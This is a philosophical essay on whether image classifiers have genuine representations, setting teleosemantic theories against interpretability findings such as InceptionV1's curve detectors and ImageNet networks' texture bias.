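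If the first picture had contained no red patch, the input would have been 0 and the weight would not have changed. Suppose instead that the second picture has a red patch but shows a fire engine, so the target is 0. The output is again 0.62, which is too high by 0.62, and the weight falls to −0.12. Over many pictures, the weight will tend to stay above 0 only if more than half of the pictures with red patches are labelled "tomato". The red-patch input then has a lasting influence on the output because it indicates the label.

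This resembles the account of learning that Dretske gave in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that indicates the light. As the rat learns, this state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske said that learning recruits the state, and that this gives the state the function of indicating the light. Training similarly recruits the red-patch input. An input that was 1 or 0 at random would have gained no lasting influence over the output.

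Food meets one of the rat's needs, while the network's target is just a number that people supply. But the fact that people choose what a system learns doesn't make the resulting function conventional. People decide, for their own purposes, what a customs dog learns to sniff out, and the state in the dog's brain that comes to indicate heroin still seems to be the dog's own representation. The dog does want its biscuit, though, whereas a classifier doesn't want anything. Whether this difference matters depends on whether functions require needs, which Dretske's examples of animal learning don't settle because animals always have needs.

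Dretske's second distinction, between inherited and acquired functions, raises a further difficulty. A network's states get their functions during training, so if we treat training as learning, these functions are all acquired. Dretske would then have to class the states with judgements rather than experiences, even if they were natural representations. But we could also compare training to evolution and the finished program to a newborn animal. Engineers often take a trained classifier and retrain only its last layer on new labels, so the functions of the earlier layers look inherited. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

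### Which histories count, and who uses the state

Shea specifies more exactly which histories matter. He proposes that correct representation explains a system's successes, which are outcomes he calls its task functions. An outcome must meet two conditions to be a task function. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different relevant circumstances. Second, the system must tend to produce it because natural selection favoured it, feedback strengthened it during learning, it helped an organism survive, or someone designed the system to produce it.

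One of Shea's examples is a machine that moves along a line to a charger, say at position 10. A register tracks the machine's position, and the machine keeps moving until the register reaches 10. If a fault makes the register read 3 too high, the machine will stop at position 7 and run out of power. The register's usual correlation with position explains how the machine reaches the charger, and its misrepresentation of position explains why the machine fails to. Shea then imagines an identical machine that an earthquake assembled by chance in an engineer's workshop. If this machine began stopping at 7 before it had ever recharged, nothing would make that a failure rather than just a change in its behavior. Once it has recharged at 10 a few times, there is reason to call stopping at 7 a failure, because reaching 10 helps explain why the machine is still running.

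A trained classifier has the task function of outputting "tomato" for pictures of tomatoes. Success with whole, sliced and half-hidden tomatoes might show that this outcome is robust, but success with a hundred almost identical photographs would not, because Shea doesn't count slight variations as different inputs. The classifier also has a suitable history in two ways, since people designed it for this task and feedback strengthened its tendency to perform it. Shea sets design aside when he explains where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. He treats learning as a separate source, and his definition mentions organisms only where the outcome has to contribute to survival. Taken literally, the definition therefore allows a classifier to have representations whose content doesn't come from anyone's intentions.

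Shea had mainly animals in mind, though, and he thinks representation explains most where several sources of function coincide. A rat that has learned to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain has a task function, but one that doesn't help it survive or breed. He counts this as a real but marginal case. A classifier would presumably be marginal too, since evolution and survival play no part in its history.

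Ruth Millikan's account puts more weight on what uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. David Papineau holds a similar view, and his *Teleosemantics* gives the example of Kenya's vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When monkeys hear the leopard call, they run into the trees. This response has helped monkeys survive when a leopard was nearby, so the call represents that a leopard is nearby. If there is no leopard, the call is false, even if most leopard calls are false alarms.

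In a classifier, the early layers produce activations and the later layers consume them. Training adjusts both so that the later layers' response to an activation tends to lead to the right label. An early activation would then represent the condition in which that response has led to correct labels. The output, however, has a consumer outside the network, which training did not shape. This consumer may be a shopper with a phone or a machine that removes stones from a conveyor belt of tomatoes. The word "tomato" on the shopper's screen means tomato because English speakers use it that way.

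Matthen's *Visual Concepts* makes a related point about the senses, using the example of a signal received by a telephone company. The signal contains a voice, interference and a code that identifies the caller. The billing system extracts the code and ignores the voice, while a telephone does the opposite. The information in the signal doesn't determine how either device should sort it. In Matthen's view, an animal's senses sort things for the animal's own purposes, which is why a bird and a mouse see different features of the same field. The classes in an image classifier reflect the purposes of the people who chose the labels, so in this respect the classifier is more like the billing system than the bird.

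Karen Neander agrees with Millikan that content depends on function, but she means the function of the system that produces a state, not of its consumer. On her view, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. *A mark of the mental* offers this as a theory of nonconceptual sensory and perceptual representations, the kind at issue here. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which has kept frogs fed because such things are often flies. A consumer-based account suggests that the frog's visual state represents food, while Neander's suggests that it represents something small, dark and moving. The same choice arises between "tomato" and "large red patch" in the small network, and it becomes pressing when a classifier makes a mistake.

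Neither account applies to a network unless training is enough like selection. In natural selection, many variants exist and some leave more descendants than others, whereas training usually adjusts a single set of weights. This seems a serious obstacle only if functions require competition between variants. If they require only a process that preserves a feature because of its effects, training qualifies, as learning in animals does.

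### Searle's objection

John Searle would say that none of this gives a machine any meaning of its own. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer notes in Chinese. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the person inside doesn't understand them. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that its symbols have only the meaning that its users give them. Philosophers call this derived meaning. The ink on a road sign has it, while the thoughts of the people who read the sign have original meaning. Searle did not think a camera would help, because it would only send more symbols into the room, and pixel values seem to fit that description.

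Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss Stevan Harnad's later version of the worry. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, since every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad proposed connecting a computer's symbols to sensory representations, including some that pick out the stable features of a category. He expected neural networks to supply these, which is roughly what an image classifier does. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's solution only moves the problem, because it doesn't explain why the sensory representations are about anything in the world.

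Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their own reply by separating representation from understanding. Searle's argument concerns understanding, and a state can represent something in a system that understands nothing. In people, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges. On the theories they rely on, these neurons represent edges because they carry information about edges and because evolution selected them for carrying it. Nobody has to interpret the neurons, and the neurons don't understand anything. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that the states of large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text, can meet the same two conditions. If that is right, a classifier's states could meet them too.

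Two readers raised objections in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that the meaning still comes from outside the system, because people produce the training data, set the targets and interpret the results. Wojciech Kryszak observed that people also adjust an ordinary industrial controller until its states guide the machinery well, and he asked what the difference was. A supporter of Shea can answer that there may be very little, since Shea's charging machine is hardly more complicated than a controller. This answer makes representation common and unimpressive, but Shea's theory was never meant to show that it was rare.

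Stegemann's objection is harder to assess. People cause the training to happen, but causing a state to have a meaning is different from assigning it one. Parents cause their children to learn words, and the children's thoughts are still their own. The fact that a network's history would remain the same if all its users died doesn't answer the objection, because the same is true of a speedometer, whose function is a standard example of a conventional one. It is more relevant that nobody decided what the activations inside a network should stand for. An engineer can intend a database entry to represent a customer's age, but she usually has no idea what a given hidden unit does, so she cannot have assigned it a meaning.

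A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, disputes this last step. An etiological function is one that a thing has because of its history. The paper names Patrick Butlin, and Simon Goldstein with Benjamin Levinstein, among those who use such functions to explain content in AI systems. It proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. Clint Hurshman had argued that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those parts. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans wanted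 durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function.

The example shows that intentions can give functions to parts that nobody knows about, so ignorance of the hidden units doesn't prove that their content is original. Deployment functions also allow for error, since a component that should carry information about tomatoes can fail to do so. The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study the insides of networks mostly want to know how a system does its present job, which may differ from the job it was trained for.

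Deployment functions make content depend on the user. Suppose that a grower uses a classifier to find tomatoes, and that a toy shop uses an exact copy to find red balls, which it labels "tomato" reliably enough for the shop. Given the same picture, the same activation could then be an error in one copy and correct in the other. This is acceptable for an instrument. A speedometer connected to a windmill may come to indicate wind speed. But it is odd for a perceptual state, because what someone sees doesn't usually change when other people find a new use for her. If a classifier had only deployment functions, Dretske would have to put it with the speedometer. The historical accounts leave open that it has functions of both kinds, and that these can differ.

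### Training with and without labels

The labels seem to be the most obvious way for human meaning to get into a network, but engineers can train a network without them by hiding part of each picture and comparing the pixel values it produces for the gap with the real ones. The arithmetic of the small network stays the same. If the input is one pixel, the target is its hidden neighbour, and both are white, with a value of 1, the weight again rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output from 0.5 to 0.62. The only difference is that the target number now records the brightness of a point instead of a person's verdict.

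For Shea and Millikan, this difference affects which functions the network acquires. A network trained on labels succeeds by agreeing with people who could recognise tomatoes, so its states are connected to tomatoes through those people's eyes and categories. If the labellers had called every persimmon a tomato, training would have reinforced the same mistake in the network. When there are no labels, no human judgement sets the standard, but the network succeeds just by getting pixel values right, so it is less clear that any of its states has the function of indicating tomatoes rather than patterns in pictures.

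Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based account to a case of this second kind. Umeå University's notice for a talk of the same title identifies the case as Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a list of numbers called an embedding. The program learns from ordinary text without labels, by predicting which words occur near each other. Mallory argues that embeddings both describe something and direct what happens next, much as a leopard call both signals a leopard and sends monkeys up trees. But an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears, so on this account the embedding of "tomato" would represent facts about the word and its neighbours rather than about the fruit. By analogy, a network that fills in missing pixels might represent only facts about pixels and their neighbours.

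Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training a network to predict can sometimes give its states the function of representing more than patterns in its input. One of their examples is networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers have found that such networks encode the positions of the pieces, and that these internal states affect the moves the networks output. Tracking the board helps a network predict moves, so training may have selected the states for that role. Something similar could happen with pictures. Tomatoes are round, so a network that registers a tomato in the visible half of a photograph can better predict the hidden half. But Coelho Mollo and Millière make their argument tentatively and think it most plausible in domains with strict rules, and photographs of kitchens are not such a domain. They also say that a network that takes pixels as input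 still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

Shea's discussion of animals suggests another reason for caution. He thinks that when an animal learns that two things go together, but this has no effect on its behaviour, the new association has at most the very general function of tracking something useful. Feedback on behaviour can make the function specific. Babies are a partial exception, since they can learn to recognise a particular face without feedback because evolution has given them a mechanism for tracking people by their faces. A network trained without labels does get feedback, but only about pixels, and it has no inherited mechanism for tracking tomatoes.

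In practice, the two kinds of training often go together. Engineers may train a network on unlabelled pictures, fix its weights, and then use labelled pictures to train one new layer on top. The theories seem to have different implications for this case. If a state's function depends on what training selected that state for, the early layers still have only the functions they got from filling in pixels, because the labelled pictures didn't change their weights. On Shea's account, a state gets its content from helping to explain how the whole system performs its task. An early activation could start to represent something about tomatoes once the new layer uses it, even though the network still produces it in the same way.

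Another kind of training makes success depend on more than labels or pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of a robot's movements. Some of their internal states persist through training because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a particular way. If a robot's training depends on whether its gripper has closed on a tomato, a state that indicates where the tomato is will help only if the tomato is there. A mistaken label can't make a failed grasp count as a success, although people still decide that the robot should pick up tomatoes, just as they decide what the customs dog should find.

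## Curve detectors: what single units in a classifier respond to and how they are used

If training can give a state the function of indicating something, we should be able to examine a real classifier and find out what one of its units indicates. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) is a detailed attempt to do this for ten units in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The units are in layer 3b, a few layers after the input. The paper claims that each unit responds to curved lines at its own orientation, and that together the ten cover every orientation. Training did not directly reward detecting curves, because the photographs are labelled by the kind of thing they show.

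The team chose curves partly because most researchers already accepted that the first layer of such a network contains edge detectors, like the small filter described earlier, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and curve detectors are close enough to the input that a person can trace how they are computed from it.

### What excites a curve unit

One way to find out what a unit responds to is to make an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Researchers call this feature visualisation or activation maximisation. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed while a procedure adjusts the pixels, step by step, to raise the activation. If the procedure starts with every pixel at 0.5 (a uniform grey), the earlier three-by-three filter reaches an activation of 3 when the right-hand column has risen to 1 and the left-hand column has fallen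 to 0. The middle column stays at 0.5 because its weights are 0, so changing its pixels would not affect the activation.

For the units in 3b, the resulting pictures always contained curves, even when the team rewarded the procedure for producing different kinds of picture. That test should have exposed any unit that responds equally to curves and to something else, such as fur. Cammarata and colleagues take this as evidence that the units are excited by curves themselves rather than by something that tends to accompany them. But the method shows only what excites a unit most strongly. Most of a unit's responses are weak, and those might be to many things other than curves.

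Unit 379, one of the ten, had a positive activation on only 11% of the ordinary photographs tested. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained curves like the one in the optimised picture. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arc. The lowest values, measured before the network replaced negative numbers with 0, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the orientation in the optimised picture.

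Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so the team checked whether the unit was responding to clocks. They could do this because the weighted sum in a 3b unit adds up separate contributions from the units before it, each equal to the earlier unit's activation times its weight. If three earlier units have activations of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 1.5, −1 and 0, they contribute 3, −1 and 0. The team made an optimised picture from the contributions behind each response, and these pictures showed the curves in the photographs.

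Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into good curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and pictures with no curve. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation, but many pictures he had filed under "no curve" excited the unit. When he looked at the contributions from earlier units, many of these pictures seemed to contain faint curves that he had missed, and the article suggests that in such cases the unit is better than a person at finding curves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier units respond to lines and small curves, so a picture made from their contributions will tend to look curved whether or not there was a curve in the photograph.

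Strong activations are so rare that they barely show on a histogram of activation values. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size, since larger activations have more influence on later layers. By this measure, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributes the rest to hand-sorting mistakes and to misfires on noisy pictures.

Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of each curve, so the researchers drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they study the visual systems of animals. Simple drawings raised the activation of unit 379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Its activation fell as the curve turned away from the angle that activated the unit most, but it responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and lighting made little difference. When the researchers rotated pictures through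 a full circle, one unit's activation fell as another's rose.

A unit that responded to any line with the right slant would produce some of these results too. The team tested this with drawings of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The unit responded somewhat when either line ran along its preferred curve, and more when the whole corner approximated the curve. Its activation rose further as the team rounded the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since changes in angle or radius that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

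### A hand-written copy

Experiments show only how a unit responds to the pictures tested. Examining the weights can explain why it responds as it does, and so how it would respond to other pictures. In *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that launched this line of research, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that studying the connections between a network's units can reveal meaningful algorithms. *Curve Circuits* (2021) applied this approach to the curve units.

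According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), the analysis sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families and followed the weights from one family to the next. Units that respond to edges feed units that respond to rough lines, which feed units for cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the units in 3b. This makes sense geometrically, since a curve is roughly a chain of short lines, each turned a little from the last. The units also become more selective in later layers. Curve units in the layer before 3b respond weakly to curves facing the opposite direction, but those in 3b don't.

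To check this account, the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce the families and their connections. They then gave this network and the original the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-set units had roughly the same activations as the learned ones. This match would be hard to explain if the researchers had badly misunderstood the algorithm.

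Matching a curve detector's activations does not show that a hand-coded unit does the same job inside the classifier. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in this kind of research, Neel Nanda says that the researchers understood the circuit's 50,000 or so weights well enough to insert hand-coded units and "(mostly) recover the original performance". He gives no figure, and he warns that image models are not his field. His open problems include how much performance a hand-written version can recover and whether it could handle colour. Even an exact figure would mean little without knowing the classifier's accuracy with its curve units switched off. If that accuracy were almost as high as before, the hand-coded units would have had little to restore.

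### Three tests for representing curves

The evidence bears on three conditions for an activation to represent curves: it should vary with curves, later layers should use it as a sign of curves, and it should be able to indicate a curve wrongly. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes conditions close to the first two. On his account, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the output. He uses "represents" in the sense in which the letter *m* in Newton's law represents mass, which may be why he doesn't add a condition about error.

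The activations of the units in 3b clearly vary with curves. Their responses to drawn curves are the best evidence, because those curves differ from one another only in known ways.

The case that the network uses its curve detectors is less complete. The causal link that Cammarata and colleagues claim is from curves to activations, which leaves open whether the activations cause anything relevant. Curve units in earlier layers do have a use, since the weights show that the units in 3b depend on them. For 3b itself, the most telling experiment inserted hand-written copies of the units, which were built to respond to curves and have no other history in the network. If the later layers work nearly as well with the copies, those layers were probably relying on the response to curves. But this argument needs the missing figures. The team also used the units to trace curves in photographs, but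 this doesn't show that the network uses them in the same way.

As with the small filter, whether these units can be wrong depends on what they are for. Unit 379 sometimes has a positive activation when there seems to be no curve, and this is a misfire only if training gave the unit the function of indicating curves. A unit in the next layer, 4a, shows that what counts as an error also depends on how a unit is described. It first seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The researchers then noticed that the photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and decided that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles. Its responses at the other two angles are errors under the first description but correct under the second. The team offers this unit as an example of how subjective the interpretation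 of a network can be.

### Finding information and finding a use for it

Most researchers who look for representations use a quicker method. They collect a layer's activations for pictures with and without some property, then train a second, very simple program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds with new pictures, the layer carries information about the property.

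It doesn't follow that the classifier uses the information. Suppose that a small network has three units, A, B and C, in its second-to-last layer and computes one score from them:

```
tomato score = 2 × A − 1 × B + 0 × C
```

If C is high whenever there is a wooden table in the picture, a probe will easily detect tables from this layer, even though the score would be the same whatever value C had. A more complicated probe can also mislead by performing the computation itself instead of reading out a result the layer already contains. The pixel values already carry all the information about tomatoes that a classifier can extract, and the whole classifier could be thought of as an elaborate probe that extracts it, but that doesn't make the pixel values a representation of tomatoes.

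To find out how a network uses an activation, researchers change it and observe the effect on the output. Setting C to 100 doesn't change the score, but lowering A by 1 lowers it by 2. DeepMind (2018) measured the importance of single units by deleting them and recording how much image classification worsened, and noted that neuroscientists do similar experiments on brains with less precision. Deletion is crude because it may give the later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation. In activation patching, researchers instead save an activation from one picture and substitute it while the network processes another. If an activation from a picture of a curve makes the network treat a picture of a straight line as if it contained a curve, the later layers use that activation as a sign of curves. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes tests of this kind as the usual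 check on claims about circuits.

The kinds of errors a classifier makes after its curve units are removed matter as much as the number of errors. If it confused plates with books but not cats with dogs, that would be better evidence that the later layers had been using the units as signs of curves than if it became slightly worse at everything, which would show only that the units do something.

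Researchers can also combine probes with interventions. Freiesleben describes a method in which Kim and colleagues train a simple probe to separate pictures that show a concept from pictures that don't. The probe yields a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers push the activations along it to see whether the classifier's output changes. In one classifier, the output for fire engines depended on colours such as red. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures used to train the probe, the direction labelled "basketball" may stand for orange, and the intervention will succeed whether it represents the object or the colour. So an intervention can show that a network uses a direction without showing what that direction represents.

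### Units that respond to several things

Unit 379 is unusual in responding mainly to one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues made three optimised pictures for another unit, using slightly different starting points and objectives, and people could make out cat heads in one, the fronts of cars in another and the bodies of bees in the third. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. The usual explanation is that there are more properties worth tracking than there are units. Since most of these properties are absent from any given picture, several can share units without much confusion.

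If that is right, a representation is often carried by a pattern across many units rather than by a single unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover such patterns. It turns the activations of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list as closely as it can. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstruction and the total size of the features, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero for any one picture.

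A case with two units shows the effect of the second penalty. Suppose that curves raise only the first unit, fur raises only the second, and wheels raise both, so that a wheel at strength 1 gives activations of 0.7 and 0.7. The autoencoder can rebuild this pair as a curve at 0.7 plus fur at 0.7, a total of 1.4, or as a wheel at 1. Both are equally accurate, but the penalty favors the wheel because its total is smaller. This result is wrong if the picture actually shows a curved piece of fur. Researchers who use this method assume that a simple explanation is more often right, which may be a good assumption about photographs but does not come from the network.

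Most of the evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from language models. Rabiza describes a study in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic turned a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, such as one for legal language and one for Hebrew text. A person who didn't know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Activating a feature also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. This second result matters more here, because people can find a pattern easy to interpret even if the network doesn't use it.

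*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the curve units. The ten units in 3b leave gaps at some orientations, and Cammarata's team had found that units which respond to curves at two different orientations help to fill them. The autoencoder produced features that match the known curve units, as well as features for orientations in the gaps. Some units that had made no sense on their own contributed to these features. So the network seems to register a curve at one of the missing angles in a pattern across units that also do other things, with no unit dedicated to that angle. A milder version of this occurs among the ten units. A curve whose angle lies between the preferred angles of two units excites both a little, and working out the angle requires both activations.

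### Whether single units stand for human concepts

Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts at all, and part of his case is against feature visualisation. The optimised picture varies with the starting point, the exact objective and chance, as the cats, cars and bees illustrate. The three-by-three filter shows why this can happen even in a simple case. Its optimised picture keeps whatever was in the middle column at the start, so someone who began with a white stripe there would end with one, and might conclude that the filter responds to stripes. Freiesleben adds that people have to interpret the pictures, which look strange and make it easy to see what one expects. A picture of what activates a unit also doesn't show what the unit does for the output.

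The objections have less force against the curve units, since the team didn't rely on optimised pictures alone. Photographs, drawings and weights all led to the same description, and someone who had only imagined a curve in an optimised picture could not have predicted the response to a drawn one. But few units have received this much attention. The team expected to spend a week on the curve units and spent months. The warning applies to the team's further claim that a glance at the optimised pictures and the photographs that activate the units most strongly is usually enough to grasp the main function of a family of units.

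Network dissection, a more systematic method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares units with concepts that people have marked in pictures. For example, a person outlines every aeroplane, and the researchers measure how well the outline matches the region where a channel is most active. A channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the outline and the active region each cover 100 squares of a grid. If they share 46 squares, they cover 154 in total, and the score is about 0.30. If they share only 8, they cover 192, and the score is about 0.04.

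Freiesleben finds those two scores unimpressive. The best examples that Bau's team displayed scored about 0.30, and the team counted a channel as representing a concept if it scored above 0.04. Even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the channels passed this threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching channel. Some concepts had many matching channels, with up to 37 for "airplane". But the matches got worse when Bau's team mixed the channels together mathematically, so individual channels correspond to concepts better than arbitrary blends do.

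A low score, however, shows only that a channel does not represent aeroplanes very well, not whether it represents something else. A channel that responds only to wings will overlap badly with outlines of whole aeroplanes, and so will one that responds to nothing in particular.

Removing units is the better test, and Freiesleben cites a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues that did this. Removing a single unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy for particular classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that even removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm to aeroplane recognition. That doesn't follow from the results for single units. If the 37 units do much the same job, removing any one of them may do little harm even if removing all of them would do a lot.

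Freiesleben also reports that Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that either encouraged or discouraged units from responding to one class more than others. Discouraging this could improve performance, and encouraging it made performance worse. So a network can classify well without a unit for each class. This is a good reason not to expect a unit for tomatoes, but a weak reason to doubt curve units, because curves occur in pictures of almost everything and a unit that responds to them needn't favour any class. Freiesleben's position leaves room for this, since he thinks networks probably do learn some human concepts along with many non-human ones, and he objects to the claim that they store them in single units.

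He challenges the field to find a network in which units are active for a human concept and removing them destroys the concept's role in the output. The curve units are perhaps the nearest thing in a classifier, but Nanda observed that very few people had worked on images and that most of the field had turned to language models. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a standard set of tools that has slowly developed, including visualisation, probes, patching and automated searches for circuits. Yet Rabiza's 2026 chapter still uses the 2021 curve study as its main example from image recognition. Researchers now also dispute whether sparse autoencoders are needed to study language models, because they can find equally sparse circuits among ordinary units if they read the activations at a different point in each layer.

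Some studies of classifiers cover more labels in less detail. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* covers all 1,000 labels of AlexNet. For each label, an algorithm ranks the network's connections by how much they contribute to that label's score and removes the lowest-ranked ones. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's result on a test of whether the reduced circuit could replace it. This locates the computation behind a label such as "tomato" more narrowly than anyone could by eye, but it doesn't show what the units in the circuit represent.

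If someone did the remaining experiments on 3b and its units passed all three tests, the units would represent curves, but it would still be unclear whether they did so perceptually. A driver who reads on a sign that the road bends to the left forms a belief that normally varies with bends in the road, guides her steering and is wrong if someone has moved the sign. But she doesn't yet see a bend. It might help to require that the state come from a sensor without passing through words. That would exclude the driver's belief but include a cruise control's internal record of speed, which comes from a sensor, governs the throttle and can be wrong.

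## The cat with elephant skin: what a classifier represents when it errs

People dispute what a classifier's states are about, though nobody disputes that a cruise control's record of speed is about speed. A picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant illustrates the problem. ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". That left almost nothing for all the kinds of cat among its labels.

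The picture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues. They wanted to find out whether networks recognise things by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, such as the outline of a cat, or by relying mostly on local textures, such as fur.

### Shape against texture

The team started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and aeroplane, and 48 pictures of textures. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of its skin or fur, and the texture for bottles was many bottles crowded together. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. A program then redrew the objects in the textures, making five pictures for each pairing of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. The team left out of the comparison the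 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The experimenters asked them which object they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group, told to ignore the shapes and report the textures, still often reported the shapes.

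GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the design that contains the curve detectors. So a network can have units that respond to curves and still classify mostly by texture, perhaps because curves also occur in feathers and scales.

To find out whether the design or the training was responsible, the team repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the shape answer 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary photographs. The network had learned to classify ordinary photographs without relying on shape because it could do so. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels square, which are too small to show the shape of most things, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary test photographs. The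 same design reached only 10.0% on the repainted pictures, even after training on them.

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and researchers have since questioned both the result and the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the 2018 pictures. Their answers scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The share of shape answers also doesn't show how much a network recognises, since one that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures but 0.49, which is no preference, on a new test with clearer pictures and a different measure. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision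 Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background of the pictures is enough to raise a network's shape score. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture.

Kim and colleagues also tested two families of larger models, both released before 2025. OpenCLIP models learn from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 models learn from pictures without labels. On the 2018 pictures, all three DINOv2 models but only one of three OpenCLIP models had a statistically significant preference for shape, while on the new test all six did. Statistical significance doesn't measure how close the models come to people's 95.9%. How a model is trained clearly affects its preference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the pictures themselves, sometimes along with their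 labels, lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do, though the results vary a lot between objects. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used a similar test with smaller pictures, standard networks mostly followed texture, but networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

So it would be a mistake to say that neural networks in general see textures and people see shapes. But the philosophical problem arises if even one network labels one picture of a cat "elephant".

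### Whether "elephant" is an error

The experiment accepted both "cat" and "elephant" as correct answers to the picture and rejected only answers such as "oven". Anyone who says that ResNet-50 was wrong to answer "elephant" is therefore making a further assumption about what its states represent.

Suppose a pattern of activations late in the network, E, raises the score for "Indian elephant". If E represents an elephant, it misrepresents what is in the picture, but if it represents elephant-like texture, it is accurate, because the picture has that texture.

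We can't decide what E represents just by finding out what triggers it. Photographs of elephants trigger E, and so do close-ups of elephant skin and the picture of the cat. If E represented whatever triggers it, its content would be something like "an elephant, or some elephant skin, or a cat with elephant skin", which is true of the cat picture. Every apparent mistake would only add another item to the list, so no state could be in error, and states like E would be no different from tree rings.

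Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such contents, and it also applies to people. A shopper who mistakes a persimmon for a tomato has a thought that tomatoes normally cause. If the thought were about whatever causes it, it would be about tomatoes or persimmons, and she would have made no mistake. A theory of content has to explain why the thought is about tomatoes alone.

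It also has to specify how far from the sensor the content lies. An elephant's wrinkled skin reflects light in a certain way, the light produces certain pixel values, and these produce E, so E varies with everything in this chain. "Elephant-like texture" could mean a statistical pattern in the pixel values, which is proximal, or a wrinkled surface in front of a camera, which is distal. The cat picture contains the pixel pattern, but no cat with such a surface stood in front of a camera.

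People's preference for shape doesn't show that "cat" is the better answer. A toy elephant has the right shape but isn't an elephant, and a real elephant behind a fence may show only a patch of skin. Shape and texture are evidence of what kind of thing is there, but neither makes something an elephant. If "cat" is the better answer, this is presumably because the program started from a photograph of a cat.

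### Patterns that people cannot see

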